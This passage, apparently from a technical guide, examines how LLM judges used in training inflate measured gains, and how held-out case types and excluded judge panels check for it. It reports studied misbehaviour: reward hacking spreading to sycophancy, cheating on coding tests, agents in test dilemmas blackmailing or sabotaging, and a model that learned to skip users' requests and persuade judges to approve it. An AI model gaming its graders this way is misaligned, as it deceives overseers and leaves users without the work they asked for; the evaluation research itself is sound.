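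Zhou also found a remedy that needs no answer key during training, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 71.9% under a prompt that only told it to recompute the solution. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%.

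These results depend on questions with one correct answer that code can match. Even if the shop's judge first wrote its own reply about the kettle, it might not know whether a different reply was worse. The size of the danger also depends on how often the model is wrong. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason step by step, it solved about 84% of problems before self-training, and the gap afterwards was only 9 points.

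### A separate test set from the same source

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, separated training and testing more carefully than most. They trained judges of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters to follow rubrics, ignore features such as length and answer order, and give the same verdict whether they scored answers singly or in pairs. While building the training set from JudgeLM's records, they also set aside a benchmark of about 1,000 items, froze it, and excluded it from every stage of training.

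The training data and the benchmark share no items, but both come from the same pipeline, and GPT-4's scores determine the winner in each JudgeLM record. Both are therefore likely to contain the same GPT-4 errors. People checked the benchmark for structural faults, inconsistent metadata and leaks from the training data, but they did not change or redo the verdicts.

When a judge is trained on labels from the same pipeline as the benchmark's labels, that common source is a confounding factor. Yang and colleagues argue that the shared pipeline lets the benchmark reflect practical performance without extra confounding factors, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the benchmark remains aligned with the training pipeline.

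They also tested on PandaLM's human labels, which lets us see how much this matters. Each figure is the percentage agreement with that set's labels.

| Judge | FairJudge benchmark | PandaLM, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before judge training | 66.4 | 69.6 |
| FairJudge-8B, the same model after training | 71.5 | 76.8 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.5 | 72.8 |

FairJudge-8B gained more on the human labels (7.2 points) than on its own benchmark (5.2), so copying its source's errors can't be the main reason for its improvement. The benchmark is less reliable for comparing different judges. JudgeLM-7B beats the much larger Qwen2.5-72B by about 2 points on the benchmark but loses to it by 6 on the human labels.

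JudgeLM may have done better because the labels came from GPT-4 or because the questions were different. It may even have trained on some of the benchmark's items, since FairJudge started from 100,000 JudgeLM records, the size of JudgeLM's own training set. On JudgeLM's separate test set, Qwen2.5-72B was ahead by 1.6 points, which suggests that shared labels alone don't explain the reversal.

Items from one source can share incidental clues to the answer as well as labelling errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two small models to find the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong, then tested them on tasks kept out of training. Both scored close to 100%. When the agents' records were continued past their original stopping point, without moving the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points in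 the same test. Training had taught the models to rely on where the records ended, a clue that was equally useful in the training and held-out tasks.

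## Testing on types of case kept out of training

Held-out cases expose a learned shortcut only if the shortcut works less well on them than on the training cases. The online shop set aside 500 of its 10,000 customer questions at random. If 300 customers had asked about broken kettles, about 285 of their questions would have gone into training and 15 into the test, so part of the test would measure how well the model answers a type of question it was trained on.

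With a held-out typology, the developer sorts the cases into types and keeps some whole types out of training, for testing only. The shop might train its model on cases about faulty goods, late deliveries and warranty claims, then test it on refund disputes and on medical questions, such as whether a customer with a pacemaker can use a heating pad.

"Held-out typology" is not a standard term, and it is imprecise, because the developer holds out types rather than the typology. Machine-learning researchers use the terms "group split" and "cluster split". Chemists use scaffold splits, which separate molecules by core structure. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks, calls its version "leave-one-task-out".

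### How much a random split flatters a model

Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, compared random splits with several alternatives on five text-classification datasets. For one alternative, they clustered the texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts) and put whole clusters in the test set. A simple classifier's accuracy was 4.5 to 13.4 points lower with this split than with a random one.

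Random splits make for easy tests partly because they can put near-duplicates in both the training set and the test set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a widely used collection of scanned documents and finds that 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. For technical specifications the figure is 82.2%, because organisations fill in the same template again and again. A language model, unlike real customers, may well use templates when it writes synthetic customer questions.

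A split can also separate the cases without making the test harder. One of Larson and Shah's methods put mostly short sentences in the training set and mostly long ones in the test set. A second classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, yet accuracy on the actual task didn't change. The shop would probably get a similar result by training on kettles and testing on toasters, since the advice is much the same, so it needs types that differ in what a good answer requires.

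### Setting up the split

The developer should write the classification before generating any data. This keeps the developer from choosing convenient types after seeing the results, and it helps keep synthetic data on the correct side of the split between training and test data. If a model writes variations on each customer question, a refund dispute can easily reappear as a slightly altered warranty claim. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) splits the real records first and gives every synthetic record its parent's ID, so that both stay in the same partition. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), where most of the training text is synthetic, the templates and phrases are split first, and none appears in more than one partition, even as a paraphrase.

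Next, the developer reserves whole types of case for the test and keeps them out of everything else, including the rubric, the judge's prompt and the choice between saved versions of the model. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that an institution's samples are no longer an untouched test once a developer has used them to adapt a system.

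Cases with different labels can still be nearly identical. "I bought this in March and it has stopped working" could open a warranty claim or a refund dispute, so the developer also has to look for near-duplicates and shared templates across types. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) compares synthetic training documents with real test documents by their weighted word counts and removes pairs with a similarity above 0.95. The closest remaining pair scored 0.91, and the average was 0.27. But a filter based on words will miss many paraphrases. *Narrow Decision Models* adds a check for shortcuts, in which a classifier given only surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, must not predict the label better than chance.

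The developer should then rotate which types are left out, because any one choice may be unusually easy or hard. With eight types, the shop could leave out two at a time and train four models. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) does this with data sources for a system that assembles juries of LLM judges. On one summarisation task, the system generalised well to three of the four sources and less well to the fourth. An average would have hidden the weak source, so the developer should report the result for each type separately. Rotation multiplies the cost of training. If the developer trains the final model on all eight types, rotation also tests only the training procedure, not the model customers will use.

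The test is coarse when it covers only a few types. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026) puts each document template entirely in one split, which leaves 11 templates for testing. None of the 11 comes from government and immigration, the source of more than a quarter of the training templates.

### The same judge on new cases

Keeping some types of case out of training tests whether the behaviour the model learned carries over to them. It doesn't correct the judge, which grades those types with the same errors as before.

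In the earlier worked example, selecting the best of four answers raised quality by 0.82 and the judge's error by 0.46. Suppose the trained model keeps both increases in full on familiar types of case, but on new types keeps 70% of the increase in quality and 90% of the increase in error. These percentages are invented.

| | Familiar types | New types |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 0.82 | 0.58 |
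| Gain in the judge's error | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Gain the judge reports | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Share of the reported gain that is error | 36% | 42% |

(The totals are exact before rounding.) The figure of 0.99 overstates the real improvement by 72%, compared with 56% on the familiar types, even though it is lower and so looks more cautious. If the percentages were reversed, so that 90% of the quality and 70% of the error carried over, error's share of the total would fall to 30%.

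The developer sees only the reported gains of 1.29 and 0.99. If neither the gain in quality nor the gain from the judge's error is larger on the new types, a reported 0.99 is consistent with a real improvement of anywhere from 0.53 to 0.82. The real improvement is 0.53 if all of the error carries over to the new types, and 0.82 if all of the quality does.

In the rubric-dropout experiments by Yang and colleagues, the two judges' scores diverged on questions kept out of training.

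### Does style travel further than substance?

In customer advice, style probably does carry over to new types of case better than specific knowledge does. A warm opening suits questions about both kettles and pacemakers, but knowing who pays the return postage on a kettle doesn't help with a question about pacemakers.

In some experiments, reward hacking learned on one type of task spread to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the reward did not encourage it. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. That model's role was to find exploits, so ordinary training may spread them less. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat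 also cheated on the harder programming problems of LeetCode, but less often than on an easier set. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives answer length as an example of a feature that can remain a target unless developers separate it from content.

The opposite can happen when the judge's error is specific to one type of case and the skill is general. Suppose the judge gives undeserved credit for citing the shop's 30-day returns policy, and the model learns to cite it. That habit gains the model nothing on a medical question. If the model has also learned to ask for missing details before giving advice, that skill will help with both shop and medical questions.

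New types of case aren't necessarily harder. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) tests a system built around four LLM judges that predicts experts' ratings of counselling sessions. Its predictions for one of the three collections correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.533 when it was trained on the other two, but at only 0.420 when it was trained within that collection. Part of the difference came from more training data, but about the same amount of data from the other two still gave 0.506.

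### How much carries over when an answer key does the grading

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured carry-over with answer keys, so a grader's preferences could not inflate the result. The models they trained were themselves judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and had to pick the correct one whichever order the answers appeared in. The researchers tested the judges on new answers to training questions and on answers to new questions.

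On competition mathematics, accuracy was lower for the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, it was lower in all 12, by 1.2 to 4.5 points. The largest drop was for a version of Mistral-24B:

| | Questions from training | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| After judge training | 81.3% | 71.1% |
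| Gain in points | 43.6 | 33.1 |

The untrained model did equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't harder. Training therefore helped more on the questions it used, but 76% of the gain carried over to unseen ones. For the other five mathematics judges trained by the same method, the share was 82% to 89%.

These percentages are probably higher than a split by type would give. The unseen questions came from the same pool as the training questions, so the experiment is closer to a random split.

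Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on older models' answers and tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. In mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Much of this drop may have occurred because the newer answers are harder to judge. The untrained judges lost 2.7 to 4.7 points too, and in four of the nine comparisons the trained judge lost less than its untrained version. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than judges trained on the older ones, which is better evidence that accuracy depends on which models' answers a judge was trained on. Splitting the questions by type doesn't test for this effect, because it comes from changes in the answers.

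### A rewrite that did worse on held-out topics

*Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent follows a written playbook to make short explainer videos as code. A second agent read an LLM judge's notes on videos about four training topics and rewrote the playbook. The system then made new videos on those topics and on four held-out ones, and the judge compared them with the old versions. The judge was therefore grading videos that its own notes had helped shape, even though no model's weights had changed.

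On a rubric scored from 20 to 100, the new videos scored 3.5 points higher on the training topics and 1.9 points lower on the held-out ones. The held-out average fell because of one video, on a poem, which scored 9.9 points lower after the rewrite. The poem was the only held-out topic of a type not used in training. The other three were science, history and worked problems, which the training topics also covered, and their scores rose by just under a point on average.

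So the result is consistent with a failure to carry over to a new type, but it rests on one video. Much of the gain on the training topics also comes from one video, about the seasons, which rose 8.7 points. After a second rewrite, overall scores rose by 3.4 points on training topics and fell by 2.7 on held-out ones. This time the videos that lost points included one of a familiar type, a science video about tides, which fell from 60.0 to 48.7 on the rubric.

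The judge's direct comparisons were more favorable. The first rewrite won 11 of 12 votes on the training topics and 8 of 12 on the held-out topics. But when Lin repeated the voting, the judge chose whichever video it saw second 81% of the time, and in the original voting it had seen the new version second in two votes out of three. When the new version came first, it won 8 of 12 votes on the training topics and 6 of 12 on the held-out topics. Testing on held-out topics could not correct for the judge's preference for the second video, because the judge had the same preference on those topics.

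Lin also read all 16 scripts from the first round and found that the new versions left out 13 facts stated in the old ones. The omissions occurred in three training topics and three held-out topics. The judge saw only still frames and a summary of the storyboard, so it could not have detected them in either group.

### Training on cases like the test

A test loses much of its value when the training data imitate it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, used an LLM judge to keep only responses without the misconduct, and trained the model on about 10,000 of them, which lowered the rate to 15%. The rate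 fell to about 3% when the responses reasoned more openly about ethics, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

Training on the imitations nearly eliminated misbehaviour on this test, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

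The researchers achieved the same improvement on the dilemmas with a much smaller set of conversations of a different type. In these, a user faces an ethical problem and asks Claude for advice, whereas in the test the AI faces the problem itself. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better on an older version of the audits. The substance of the training seems to have carried over to a different type of case. The quality of the answers mattered as well as the type of conversation. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), the rate on the test was 19%.

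The low score after the advice training is better evidence than the same score after training on imitations, because the dilemmas were a type of case kept out of the advice training. However, the researchers compared many datasets by their results on the dilemmas, which helped them identify the best one, so the dilemmas weren't an entirely untouched test. The audit is therefore a useful second check.

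Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas, but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the dilemmas.

### If a language model writes the typology

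Developers may ask a language model to list the types of case, and that model may come from the same family as the judge and the model they are training. It could then leave out the cases that all three models handle badly. A list for the shop might include refund disputes and medical questions but omit messages from customers who are mistaken about what they bought, or who write on behalf of a relative who has died. The test will not cover the missing types, however carefully the developer splits and rotates the list.

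Agreement between people and models on the names of types is only mildly reassuring. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) had a person name 15 categories of reasoning step from examples, without seeing the names a language model had given them. Eight of the person's names matched the model's exactly, six matched in part and one did not match. But the categories were already set, so the comparison couldn't show whether any were missing.

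Another check is to have outsiders write the cases. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, DeepSeek-V3 drafted 253 of the 385 test cases and was also part of the system being tested. The researchers therefore collected 77 more cases from four people at another institute, who had seen only the list of categories. Adding the DeepSeek component still improved results on these cases, by 11.7 and 18.1 points in two set-ups. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from DeepSeek's way of writing cases. The outsiders still worked from the researchers' categories, so their cases would share any gaps in the list. For *ReasonSTL* (2026), which translates plain-language requirements into formal logic, people wrote about 200 test items without the templates that had produced the rest of the data.

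A gap in the list of types limits what the test covers but doesn't invalidate results on the listed types. If the shop's model does badly on refund disputes, that result stands no matter who wrote the list. The risk is treating good results on the listed types as evidence about all customers. To find the gaps, the shop could have its support staff sort a few hundred real questions into the model's types, then count how many fit none of them.

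## Grading with a panel of judges kept out of training

Testing on new types of case still leaves the grading to the same judge, so a developer can also have judges that played no part in training score the finished model. The online shop might train its model on one judge's scores and ask three other judges to compare the old and new answers. These judges won't repeat the training judge's errors exactly, so they should give the model less credit for having learned them. How much less depends on how far their errors overlap with the training judge's.

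### Degrees of exclusion

At a minimum, a judge kept out of training must not have scored, selected or labelled any of the training data. GPT-5.4 meets this condition as the judge of LLM-jp-4 because gpt-oss-120b selected the training data.

A judge that labelled no training data can still shape the model if the developer consults it during development. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good versions of its model, and an outside judge's errors make their average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 0.08 above the average of the ten. If the developer releases that version and reports the same score, it counts 0.08 of judge error as improvement. Rewriting prompts until the judge's score rises has a similar effect. A fully excluded judge therefore has no part in the data, the prompts or the choice of version. Keeping a judge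 excluded is hard, because a developer that reads the panel's verdicts on this year's model will probably use them to plan next year's.

A judge kept out of training may still belong to the same family as the training judge, a model that wrote training text, or the trained model itself. For example, GPT-5.4 did not produce LLM-jp-4's labels, but it is in the same family as the training judge, gpt-oss-120b, because both come from the same developer.

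Published information about a model's origins is only a rough guide to which other models it is related to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

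New judges also don't help with a faulty rubric if they grade with it, as the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues showed.

### Mean, majority or unanimity

Verga and colleagues proposed panels of LLM judges in 2024. Their panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges across six datasets, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026).

A panel needs a rule for combining its verdicts. Suppose three judges check whether an answer explains how to return the kettle, and two accept it. The mean gives the answer two-thirds of the credit, a majority rule gives it all the credit, and a unanimity rule gives it none.

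Now suppose that each judge wrongly accepts 20% of inadequate answers and wrongly rejects 20% of adequate ones.

| Rule | Undeserved credit, independent mistakes | Undeserved credit, identical mistakes | Credit wrongly denied, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 20% | 10.4% |
| All three must accept | 0.8% | 20% | 48.8% |

Averaging the judges' scores makes the result steadier but does not change the average error. A majority rule removes mistakes that only one judge makes. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates undeserved credit if the mistakes are independent, but it also rejects almost half of the adequate answers. No rule helps if the judges always make the same mistakes.

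An excluded panel improves only the measurement of what a model learns, while an ensemble of judges whose combined score is the reward can improve the learning itself. Every member of the ensemble is a training judge, however, so the model can learn whatever errors they share. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models and found that they reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. A judge used to train a model can't also serve on that model's excluded panel, so a developer who wants both an ensemble and a panel has to divide the available judges between them.

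### How much of the error an excluded judge repeats

The training judge's score is J = Q + B, quality plus judge-specific error. An excluded judge has its own error, B′, which can be split into a part that follows the training judge's error and a part that doesn't:

B′ = bB + e.

The slope b is how much the excluded judge's error rises, on average, when the training judge's error rises by one point. The remainder, e, is unrelated to B and, by assumption, to quality. Selecting answers by J raises Q and B but has no systematic effect on e. The excluded judge therefore reports

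ΔJ′ = ΔQ + bΔB.

In the worked example, selecting the best of four answers raised quality by 0.82 and the training judge's error by 0.46. Assuming again that the model acquires both in full, an excluded judge would report:

| Slope b | Inflation | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same errors as the training judge) | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 0 | 0.82 |
| −0.25 (partly opposite errors) | −0.12 | 0.71 |

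The figures are exact except for rounding. A slope of 0.5 halves the inflation, so the reported gain overstates the real one by 28% instead of 56%.

When a panel averages its members' scores, the measured gain equals the quality gain plus the judges' average slope times ΔB. Three judges with slopes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore inflate the gain by 0.23, the same amount as one judge, or thirty, with a slope of 0.5.

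More judges do help with e. Some of the changes training makes to the model's writing will happen to please or annoy a particular judge. Suppose this shifts each judge's reported gain by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. One judge would report a gain of 1.06 give or take 0.3, and the average of nine would be 1.06 give or take 0.1. The real gain is still 0.82, so a larger panel can make the shop more confident in a figure that is too high.

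Choosing judges with low slopes would be better, but the slopes can't be worked out from the judges' scores alone. Two judges' scores rise and fall together partly because both track quality and partly because they share errors. In the example, a slope of 0.5 gives the two judges' scores a covariance of 1.28, of which 1 comes from quality. The covariance could also be 1.28 if the judges shared no errors but the answers varied more in quality.

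Human ratings can be used to tell whether two judges agree because they are both right or because they share the same errors. A single rating per answer is less reliable for this. If a rater marks a good answer too low, both judges will seem to have overrated it, and their errors will look more alike than they are.

### Models tend to make the same mistakes

The slope would be near zero if models from different developers made unrelated errors. Kim and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

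Some wrong options would tempt almost anyone, so some agreement beyond what random picking would produce is to be expected. But agreement also depended on which models were compared. In the second collection, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for those with the same base architecture. It was also higher when both models were accurate, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. Developers would naturally put strong models on a panel, but those may be the models whose errors overlap most.

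Kim and colleagues also studied a task closer to a judge's work, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Between models from different companies, the ratings' differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. If two judges' errors are equally large, the slope equals the correlation between those errors, so a correlation of 0.65 would leave 0.30 of the 0.46 in the worked example. The models' errors may actually overlap less than this, because mistakes in the human ratings add to the correlation.

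*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. After controlling for the models' accuracy, they found partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and the judges' marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate.

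Goel and colleagues conclude that using a held-out judge isn't enough. Their evidence is correlational, and they point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Kohli measured how much independent information a whole panel contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

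k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For this panel the result is 2.18. With that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, while judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels.

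The best single judge did about as well as the panel on these items and clearly better on two other datasets. A panel is still useful because, without human labels, a developer would have to guess which judge is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on the second dataset but only third on the first.

Kohli's calculation counts the errors that panel members share with one another, but circularity depends on the errors they share with the training judge. Three closely related judges might therefore provide little more than one effective vote and still be good at grading a model trained on a very different judge's scores.

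In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike Kohli's panel, it outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those correlations held for the worked example, and the judges' errors were equally large, a new judge from the training judge's family would reduce the inflation from 0.46 to 0.25, and one from another family would reduce it to 0.16.

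Using a different kind of model may not avoid the overlap either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which choose from a fixed set of verdicts without writing any text. The two kinds of model made correlated errors, and the LLM judges repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one decision model. Possible causes include training on similar material, reading rubrics too literally and disagreement among the human raters, but the data couldn't separate them. If the rubric left out a convention that the human raters followed, every judge would make the same mistake regardless of its training.

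### Whether judges favour their own family

If judges favour models from their own family, the choice of panel members can change which model wins. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges and answers from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders on 194 prompts, and no judge assessed its own answers.

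Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Comparing the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others would mix favouritism with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen's judge favours its own family by 16 points and Yi's doesn't at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The figures below are the share of comparisons each family won, with ties counted as half.

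| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families scored 3.4 to 8.4 points higher with their own judge. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for quality with blind human labels, though the two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items. It shrank by 61% when they accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge, which fits the earlier findings on self-preference and familiarity.

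At the average lift of 6.7 points, one related judge in a panel of four would raise a model's result by about 1.7 points, which could decide a close contest. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. However, these models are fairly old, and they were weak judges in that reversing the order of the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases.

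More recent studies have found little or no family effect. In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models described alien creatures, and a panel of Claude, Gemini and GPT judges counted how many of ten biological features differed from those of Earth animals. Four of the ten models had a judge from their own family. When the researchers removed that judge, all four kept their rank.

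Removing a moderately biased judge can leave the ranking unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 5.14 out of 10, only 0.17 above the next model. Since each judge supplies a third of the score, the Claude judge could have favoured Opus over that model by about half a point without its removal changing their order. Judges' taste can affect scores less in this task than in a choice between two answers, because the rules specify what counts as a difference. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen caution that their panel can't remove agreement that comes from shared training text.

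In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score stories. A judge's character changed its scores for the same stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family "only slightly".

These results make family a sensible criterion for choosing a panel. But choosing by family does not guarantee independence, because a judge with no family favouritism can still overrate the same things as the training judge.

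### A model that also deceived a judge outside its training

Liu and colleagues found a much larger failure in their chain of models, in which gpt-oss-120b both taught the training judges and graded the final models. Some training judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first because they had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores.

Training with the direct judges led to ordinary over-optimisation. Most of the models reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them eventually fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

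With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. Gpt-oss-120b's score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Rising reference scores usually suggest real improvement, so a developer watching only the scores would have had no reason to stop.

The researchers then read the outputs. A Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to avoid doing what the user asked and to fill its answer with text that persuaded the judge to approve. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. Even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target the tactic, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

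They also tested the model on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, as the judge. The questions were of a different kind, and the judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On creative writing, the Llama model still beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 89.6% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

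This is limited evidence about excluded panels. GPT-4.1 wasn't used for the labels, but it comes from OpenAI, as does gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because GPT-4.1's versions are more stable. A panel with judges from other developers might have disagreed. The first Llama model scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, and the Qwen models trained the same way didn't match its results on the benchmark.

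Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. On ordinary answers, the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the judge trained with that reasoning (0.851 against 0.859, where 1 is complete agreement). Yet models trained with these judges earned high scores only from their training judge, not from gpt-oss-120b. Two judges' agreement on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will fail on the same unusual ones. A slope estimated before training could be far too low for the answers the model writes after training.

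### Holding one judge back

Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, planned for circularity from the start when they built ShopRanker, a family of models that rank products for online shoppers. For training, Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma-4-31B chose the better of two products, and the researchers kept about 4,400 pairs on which the two judges agreed whichever product was shown first. They did not use DeepSeek-V4-Pro to label the training data, but added it to the panel that labelled the test data.

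The test panel judged 23,000 pairs. A judge counted as abstaining if its choice changed with the order of the products. The researchers kept the 10,511 pairs on which at least one judge made a choice and no two judges chose differently. All three judges chose the same product on 1,843 of these pairs, and only one judge made a choice on 4,223.

If ShopRanker had merely learned the training judges' errors, its lead over other models should shrink where DeepSeek's judgment helped decide the choice. Xue and colleagues tested this by comparing ShopRanker with Jina-m0, the strongest open ranking model built by others, on the pairs without a unanimous choice.

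| Pairs | Lead of the 8-billion-parameter ShopRanker | Lead of the 4-billion-parameter ShopRanker |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training judges chose | 5.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek chose, perhaps with one other judge | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| All three chose | 5.7 points | 5.5 points |

The lead was smaller where DeepSeek took part in a non-unanimous choice, as expected under circularity, but it remained. Xue and colleagues write that their test "bounds a training-family effect rather than removing it".

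DeepSeek also voted on all the unanimous pairs. When these are added to the other pairs on which DeepSeek chose, the larger model leads by about 3.6 points, compared with 4.2 on the whole test, and the smaller model by about 2.1, compared with 2.0. Because the released labels never contradict DeepSeek's choices, these leads are close to what the models would have had with DeepSeek as the only judge. So having the training judges on the panel seems to have added little to ShopRanker's lead.

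That still leaves errors DeepSeek shares with the training judges. As a further check, Claude Opus 5 judged 45 of the test pairs without seeing the labels and agreed with them on 43. Xue and colleagues call this a consistency check, not human validation, and no shopper has confirmed the labels.

### A panel that separates two kinds of favouritism

DeShong and colleagues chose the judges for their dental hygiene coach to test two possible biases separately. A judge might favour a student model from its own family, or a student trained on text written by a model from its own family. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training conversations, and the students were Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B.

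| Judge | Related to a student | Related to the data's author |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | no |
| Granite-4.2-30B | yes | no |
| Gemma-4-31B | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no |

Each type of related judge has a neutral one for comparison. If Qwen3.8-27B favoured its own family, it should rate the Qwen student higher, relative to the Granite student, than Gemma does. Comparing the two students under the same judge matters because judges differ greatly in strictness. Average correctness scores for the Granite student ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 across the five judges, while no judge's scores for the two students differed by more than 0.04.

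The study made 14 such comparisons, covering two related judges and seven criteria, and none showed clear favouritism. The only clear difference went the other way, as Qwen3.8-27B judged the Qwen student's correctness less favourably than Gemma did. With 200 answers per student and many scores close to the maximum, the test could have missed a small bias. The test for the second bias, described earlier, also found no consistent effect.

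The panel also exposed a disagreement that voting can't settle. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag 39 of the answers for invented claims, and the Qwen student wrote 29 of those answers. A majority rule would discard all 39 flags, whether GPT-6.1 Sol flagged too readily or caught real errors that the other judges missed. No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers, so DeShong and colleagues propose including these cases in a later expert review. Their procedure uses code instead of judges for any check with a definite correct answer.

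## Checks by code that a judge cannot override

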